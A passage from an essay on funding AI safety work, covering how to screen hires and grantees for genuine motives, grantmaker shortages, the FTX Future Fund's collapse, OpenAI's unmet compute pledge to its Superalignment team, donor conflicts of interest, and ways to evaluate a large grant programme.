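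Schubert, who said he was not well informed about the complaints, thought self-deception was a bigger problem than fraud. People may persuade themselves that the project they want to do is also the most valuable. Low pay would not keep them out, because someone who believes in a useless project may happily work on it for very little.

Another participant in the debate expected deception to become easier as more people learned how effective altruists talk. In the screening example, suppose better preparation raises the pass rate of applicants who don't care from 30 to 60 per cent. The share of successful applicants who care then falls to 67 per cent at low pay and 47 per cent at high pay. Willingness to accept less money might then be useful as separate evidence that an applicant cares, because someone who has learned to talk well still loses just as much money by taking a pay cut.

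The essay that warned against high salaries describes a case its author saw first-hand. Two people who did not share their organisation's values disrupted the work of ten others and almost drove out some of the best. The case shows how much damage bad hires can do in a small team, but nothing in the story suggests that the two came for the money. The same author worked for activist groups for two and a half years for about £800 a month, which suggests that some people will work for very little if they believe in the cause.

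It is also unclear how many salaries were high enough to attract people for the wrong reasons. One participant cited an operations job at 80,000 Hours that paid £58,400 and required about a year's experience, while a friend with two or three years' experience at a London law firm earned £40,000 to £50,000. For some young people in Britain, the best-paid job they could get was in effective altruism. Others had taken pay cuts of more than 70 per cent to work in it, and someone who had hired for effective altruist organisations said that good candidates often had offers from technology or finance companies. The danger was probably greatest in junior operations jobs, where the salary could exceed what applicants would earn elsewhere.

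Grants that are easy to apply for raise a similar problem, even if the sums are modest. In Ashraf and colleagues' model, people apply only if their chance of success makes the effort worthwhile. Suppose an applicant values her time at $100 an hour and has a 5 per cent chance of a $50,000 grant, worth $2,500 on average. She would fill in a two-hour form but not a 40-hour one. A stronger applicant with a 50 per cent chance would complete either. A longer form deters weak applicants, but it also wastes strong applicants' time and does little to stop a skilled bluffer who expects to win.

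### Remedies

The Ugandan experiment supports describing a job candidly. J-PAL reports that after seeing the results, BRAC began to stress that its health workers were volunteers and to play down the earnings. That may attract more committed people, but it can also put off good applicants who need the money. A safety group could state the salary and explain just as plainly what the researcher will do, whether she may publish, and how long the funding will last. Candour about pay is not a complete solution. The most informative of the three leaflets gave BRAC's average earnings, but women recruited with it were still 8 percentage points more likely to quit than those who had seen the lowest figure.

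References can reveal things that interviews don't. Three of the five members of each Zambian panel came from the local neighbourhood committee, so they could know how an applicant had treated people before the job existed. The panels did not favour applicants with relatives in local politics or health centres. A safety group could ask former colleagues whether a candidate had ever given up a favourite idea because of evidence against it. In such a small field, though, a referee may be the candidate's friend or hope to work with the candidate later.

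Paid work trials show whether an engineer can do the job, but they show less about motives, because almost anyone can behave well for two weeks. A group can learn more by setting a task in which the honest answer is disappointing, such as checking a promising result that contains a hidden flaw. A candidate who reports the flaw has shown the kind of honesty the job needs, whatever her reasons for applying. Schubert similarly advises testing directly for traits such as resisting wishful thinking instead of guessing at them from a candidate's salary demands.

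An employer can also deter candidates who doubt they will pass a trial period by paying less during it and more afterwards. Suppose a candidate could earn $200,000 a year elsewhere. A safety group offers her $75,000 for a six-month trial, $25,000 less than she would otherwise earn in that time, then $250,000 a year for two years if she passes. Over those two years, she would earn $100,000 more than she would elsewhere. If she thinks she has a 90 per cent chance of passing, that extra pay is worth $90,000 to her on average, well above the $25,000 she gives up. If she thinks she has a 20 per cent chance, it is worth only $20,000, so she would be better off financially staying where she is.

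This arrangement deters people who expect to fail, so it works only if the trial is hard to pass without caring about the work. It also favours candidates with savings, so someone with a family to support may need a loan or a larger first payment. The decision at the end of the trial is easiest for engineering and for research with measurable results. In conceptual alignment research, six months may be too short to judge a candidate.

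## Giving out the money and checking what it achieves

Donors, like employers, have to judge people whose work is hard to check. They usually leave this to grantmakers, who find projects, assess them and follow them up on a funder's behalf. The Counterfactual puts the number of grantmakers in AI safety at 30 to 60, counting only people who investigate and recommend grants. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving made this estimate in about 20 minutes in March 2026 and had little confidence in it. He got 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders and advisers. A summer 2026 edition of Manifund's digest lists 109 staff at eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient Giving, but some of the 109 probably manage or support the others, so 30 to 60 is plausible. If that many people handle the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each is responsible for $31 million to $62 million on average.

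Another widely quoted figure is that three people at Coefficient Giving granted $140 million for technical AI safety in 2025. It comes from *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025), a job advertisement by one of the three. He wrote it before the end of the year, so the $140 million was a forecast. The team had tripled over the previous year, so fewer than three people did the work for part of that time. Colleagues outside the team also handled the non-technical side of some large grants.

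### Whether more grantmakers mean more good grants

Mendel claims that when the team tripled, its grants also roughly tripled, from $40 million in 2024, while the "distribution of impact per dollar" stayed about the same. The Counterfactual wrongly credits this claim to Mendel's former colleague Julian Hazell. If Mendel is right, the new staff found excellent projects as well as mediocre ones. In his main example, a researcher asked for $10,000 of computing and Mendel encouraged him to plan something bigger. The researcher and a colleague received $1 million and founded Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proof to check software. They told Mendel they would probably not have planned anything so ambitious without him.

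Theorem later raised money at a high valuation, which shows that investors liked it but not that it made AI safer. An earlier advertisement, *New roles on my team*, written when the technical programme was giving about $25 million a year, predicted that more staff would quickly lead to "more and better grants". The team did make more grants, but the only evidence of the grants' quality in either advertisement is the team's own opinion.

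Outside experts could test that opinion by scoring a random sample of grants from before and after the expansion, without knowing when each grant was made or who recommended it. Suppose they score 40 old grants and 120 new ones out of ten, and scores typically vary by 2.5 points. They would probably notice if the average had fallen by 1.3 points, but could easily miss a fall of half a point. They might also learn little about the best grants. Alexander Berger told Asterisk's audience that Coefficient Giving works like a venture capital fund, in which perhaps 1 per cent of bets produce the whole portfolio's value. At that rate, a sample of 120 grants has a 30 per cent chance of including none of these successes.

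Others at Coefficient Giving also think that a shortage of grantmakers holds the field back. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expects a new recruit to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He writes that if Coefficient hires one fewer person, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Giving away $3.7 billion a year, a tenth of Ransohoff's lower estimate, would take about 120 grantmakers at $30 million each.

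Some readers were not convinced. One, a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient needed so many more people if temporary staff could give out millions of dollars after a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from other funders, some would spend extra money on less valuable work, and some are waiting for a review. He added that the new staff would spend most of their time planning and finding founders for new organisations, which takes far longer than answering applications.

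Another reader divided the roughly 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people each, or about three organisations of ordinary size, which seemed a light load. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this leaves out people who would work on AI safety if they had funding.

The shortage therefore seems real for starting organisations and much less severe for renewing grants to known ones. Slow procedures also caused part of it. In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for an institute he founded to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. But with fewer people involved in each decision, a bad grant is more likely to be approved.

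Coefficient could also accept weaker candidates. It has been reluctant to lower its standards much, and Mendel was the only candidate left when he got his job. Suppose a weaker grantmaker would make $30 million of grants worth 20 per cent less than usual, and that money loses 10 per cent of its value each year it goes unspent. Waiting would be better if a stronger grantmaker could place the money next year, because the delay would lose only 10 per cent. But if the delay would be three years, it would lose 27 per cent, and Coefficient should hire the weaker candidate now.

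### Regrantors, open calls, prizes and pooled funds

*What's wrong with grantmaking* distinguishes passive grantmaking, in which a funder evaluates the proposals it receives, from active grantmaking, in which it looks for gaps and for people to fill them. A passive funder needs applicants who can both think of a good project and run it. An active funder can supply the idea, but this takes more of its staff's time.

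The number of grants a funder can handle also depends on how large the grants are. The table uses Manifund's figures and includes Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation.

| Funder | Staff on AI safety, 2026 | Grants in 2025 | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | 226 | $1.8m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2 | 27 | $370,000 |
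| Manifund | 1 | 234 | $26,000 |

Manifund can make so many grants with one employee partly because it uses regrantors, people who receive a budget and decide themselves how to spend it. A reader of Mendel's advertisement reported that many good candidates did not want to leave research but would be interested in regranting. Regrantors know people and ideas that a large funder would miss. But they may fund their friends, and nobody compares the best project one regrantor rejected with the weakest project another funded.

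Open calls reach people the funder doesn't already know, but reading the applications takes a lot of staff time. If 1,000 people apply and each application takes two hours to read, one person would need a year of full-time work to read them all, and a funder that rejects 95 per cent would make 50 grants. Coefficient closed one of its open calls so that staff could spend more time on active grantmaking.

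The Counterfactual suggests billion-dollar prizes for solving major technical problems. A prize costs little to run until somebody wins it, but researchers need an income while they work. Prizes also work better for finding measurable faults than for conceptual research.

In a pooled fund, several donors share the same staff. AISTOF, a fund that tries to fill urgent gaps, raised $30 million over three years with one full-time employee. The new Lightcone Commons planned to make its recommendations two months after its first application deadline, and to run four rounds a year.

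Rob Reich told the same audience that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, finished within their lifetimes and run by a small staff, and that they can usually have only two of these. He suggests giving the money to an organisation such as Coefficient Giving. This keeps the donor's staff small, but the organisation has to hire the grantmakers. Coefficient has grown to about 180 people in ten years.

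### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund tried several of these methods at once. Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation launched it in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Nick Beckstead ran it with four colleagues, including William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism.

Because large funders do not always hear about the best opportunities, the Future Fund (2022) invited 21 part-time regrantors to each distribute between $250,000 and a few million dollars within about six months. It also held an open call. In its first public update that June, the Future Fund (2022) wrote that its main aim for the year was to run "bold and decisive tests" of new ways to fund projects.

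The fund gave around $100 million in grants according to the EA Forum, while the fund itself counted about $160 million in commitments. Some of the difference may be money it promised but never paid. Even the lower figure is more than $10 million a month.

The whole FTX Future Fund team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported on their open letter, in which they wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from his customers, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

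Some recipients never got the money they were promised. Others tried to repay their grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). American bankruptcy law can let a failed company's administrators recover payments it made before it collapsed, to repay its creditors. A nonprofit that had already spent its grant on salaries might therefore owe money it no longer had.

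People who had changed careers because of the fund also suffered. One participant in effective altruism remembers many people leaving their jobs to start AI safety organisations when the available money seemed to have doubled. The same person guesses that perhaps hundreds made choices they later regretted, though nobody has counted them. After the collapse, more organisations were competing for about as much money as before, so it was harder to get good projects funded than it had been in 2021.

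The movement's dependence on a few fortunes was visible in advance. In *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*, Lewars (2022) calculated that about 85 per cent of its expected funding came from two sources, whose value depended on two or three volatile assets. He wrote that people mentioned the danger but rarely changed their forecasts because of it. He also worried that some groups had bought buildings they could no longer afford to run.

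### Spending badly and spending too little

Six months before the collapse, MacAskill's *EA and the current funding situation* (2022) described two ways donors could fail with so much money. They could fail by commission, such as by funding harmful projects, wasting money or damaging the movement's culture, or by omission, if they were too timid to turn the money into results. MacAskill thought failures by omission were less noticeable and possibly more likely. For example, if the Future Fund gave $300 million in 2022, that would still be $1.2 billion less than the yearly return he expected on its funders' wealth.

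His warnings about the risks of commission covered extravagance, muddled thinking and mediocre projects that survive because money is easy to get, but not a dishonest donor. He argued in an essay that frugality is good evidence of moral commitment because it is hard to fake. In the same essay he considered it awesome that Bankman-Fried drove a Toyota Corolla, which turned out to be poor evidence of such commitment.

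MacAskill warned that funding could fall sharply if FTX crashed, but he advised the movement to prepare mainly for more money, because it would have more impact if funding grew. He argued that an organisation able to absorb large sums could always choose not to use them. FTX's collapse showed that preparing for more money is low-risk only if the preparations can be reversed. An organisation can drop a list of possible projects, but a researcher who has given up her job can't always get it back, and a group that has signed a ten-year lease can't always get out of it.

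Later events gave the argument about omission some support. Coefficient Giving admitted in its review of 2024 that it had expanded its technical safety spending too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. In 2019 it had given $250,000 to a student-run summer programme that became MATS, which now trains around 100 people at a time. If Coefficient had turned the students down, hardly anyone would have noticed the mistake.

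The collapse of FTX is therefore weak evidence that donors were trying to spend too much on AI safety, but much stronger evidence that they should keep promised money in safe assets. A donor who promises $100 million a year for two years could first sell enough shares to put $200 million into short-term government bonds. If the share price then fell by 80 per cent, the donor could still pay every recipient.

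### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A company that stays in business can also fail to deliver resources it promised. In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It pledged to give this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, after both the team's leaders had resigned, people familiar with its work told journalists that the team had never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

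The wording of the pledge also left room for disagreement. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team could reasonably have expected 20,000 chips throughout the four years. The company could have replied that it owed only a quarter of that each year, or that it would provide most of it in the fourth year. The pledge was also for a fixed amount, though it sounded like a lasting share of the company's computing. If OpenAI's supply grew to a million chips, 20,000 would be only 2 per cent of the total.

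A recipient can avoid some of these problems by asking for a set number of chip-hours each month, a start date and a cash payment if the chips do not arrive. An outsider should be able to inspect the usage records. Nvidia's promise of $250 million of computing for British researchers needs similar detail, because Nvidia sets the price and so determines how much computing they get. A group should wait for a promised resource to arrive before hiring people who would have nothing to do without it.

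### Taking money from the companies under review

Much of the money will come from people who own shares in AI companies, and some recipients may have to judge those companies. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI companies ask independent bodies to review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. But a reviewer that meets this requirement could still depend on donations from people who own Anthropic shares. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, pointed out that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews.

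Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because it serves Anthropic's interests. Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether Coefficient refused because of these ties or because it thinks a campaign to halt AI is unlikely to work.

Karnofsky defends an approach in which companies take more and more precautions that do not slow them down. Critics call this motivated reasoning. Even if he is sincere, donations from Anthropic's staff would still be skewed, because people who believe that careful companies should keep building AI are more likely to work there and so to own its shares. If they each fund what they believe in, a lot of money will go to research that companies can use and little to campaigns that would restrain them.

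The new donors could also make some organisations more independent. By one estimate from early 2025, many AI safety groups received about 80 per cent of their budgets from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. A second large donor would let these groups disagree with the first. The press has a similar problem, since Transformer and Asterisk, which report on these donors, disclose that they receive money from Coefficient Giving.

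Jeff Kaufman argues that gifts from Anthropic's donors are less risky for recipients than FTX's were, because nobody would reclaim lawful gifts even if the AI industry collapsed. But a reviewer may still worry about losing next year's gift. Suppose a reviewer gets $6 million of its $10 million budget from Anthropic's shareholders. If the shareholders stopped giving after a critical report, the reviewer would have to dismiss more than half of its staff. If it accepted at most $2 million from them and kept $2 million in reserve, it could publish the report and keep all its staff for a year.

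Donors could also pay for several years in advance, in cash, so that the reviewer gains nothing if the company's shares rise. They could give through a pooled fund that chooses reviewers without consulting donors. The contract should let the reviewer publish its findings without the company's permission, except for details that would help attackers. A second reviewer with different funders could repeat some of the tests. The OpenAI Foundation would be a poor choice to fund a second review of Anthropic, because its wealth depends on OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

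### Checking a $100 million programme

Donors tend to learn about their grants from success stories, which can be misleading. Over 80 per cent of MATS's former participants report that they work in AI safety or security, but some of them would have done so without the programme. In 2017, Coefficient's grant to OpenAI looked like a way to gain influence, but one of Muehlhauser's readers calls it "fairly terrible" with hindsight. Donors can learn from such a review that a grant failed to achieve its purpose, but not what would have happened without it.

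Planned comparisons can reveal more. MacAskill gives the example of No Lean Season, an anti-poverty programme that a prestigious start-up school had backed. A randomised trial found that it achieved less than its organisers had hoped. After this result, and after ending their relationship with a partner organisation, they closed the programme and published their reasons.

Suppose a donor plans to spend $100 million in a year, with $90 million for ten large projects, $8 million for small grants of $20,000 each, and $2 million for checking the results.

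1. **Write down predictions before paying.** For each large project, the grantmaker states what should happen within a year, how likely it is and who will measure it. If ten projects each had a 70 per cent chance of success and only three succeeded, the grantmaker was almost certainly overconfident. Such a poor result would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

2. **Hide the names from reviewers.** Three outside experts each assess 40 pieces of work, some from groups the programme did not fund. At ten hours a piece and $150 an hour, this costs $180,000. Reviewers will recognise some of the authors, since the field is small, so they should record their guesses. The programme can then check whether they gave higher scores to people they recognised.

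3. **Compare successful applicants with rejected ones.** The programme first funds the clearly good applications for small grants and rejects the clearly bad ones. It then draws lots among 200 borderline applicants, funding 100 of them at a cost of $2 million. Two years later, reviewers judge how many in each group have done useful safety work. With groups of this size, the programme would probably detect a difference between 60 and 40 per cent. With 15 people in each group, it would probably miss it. Some rejected applicants will find money elsewhere, as in the NIH study, so the programme should ask them. Ten large projects are too few for such a lottery.

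4. **Publish the failures.** The programme lists every grant when it makes it, so that disappointing ones cannot quietly disappear. Teams will hide bad news if it costs them their jobs, so a team that reports early that its idea has failed should get six months' pay to finish properly. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, has published anonymised descriptions of applications it narrowly rejected, and a larger funder could do the same.

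5. **Decide in advance when to stop.** Somebody other than the grantmaker who chose the project should apply the rules, because few people like to admit that they wasted $9 million.

| What happens | What the programme does |
|---|---|
| Two outside tests in a row find no improvement | Ends the project with six months' notice |
| More than 30 per cent of a grant is unspent after a year | Delays the next payment |
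| The work turns out to help capabilities more than safety | Stops publication and asks outsiders whether the project should continue |
| Borderline applicants do as well without money as with it | Funds fewer borderline applicants |
| The donor's shares lose half their value | Pays existing grants from the reserve and makes no new ones |

Reich warns that demanding measurable results within a year will discourage the risky, long-term work that philanthropy can support better than markets or governments. The first rule in the table would therefore be wrong for a team looking for a new theory of alignment. The programme could instead promise such a team three years of funding and ask it each year what it has ruled out, what it now expects to find and what evidence would change its mind. Reviewers can judge whether the answers are honest and specific long before anyone knows whether the theory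 is right.
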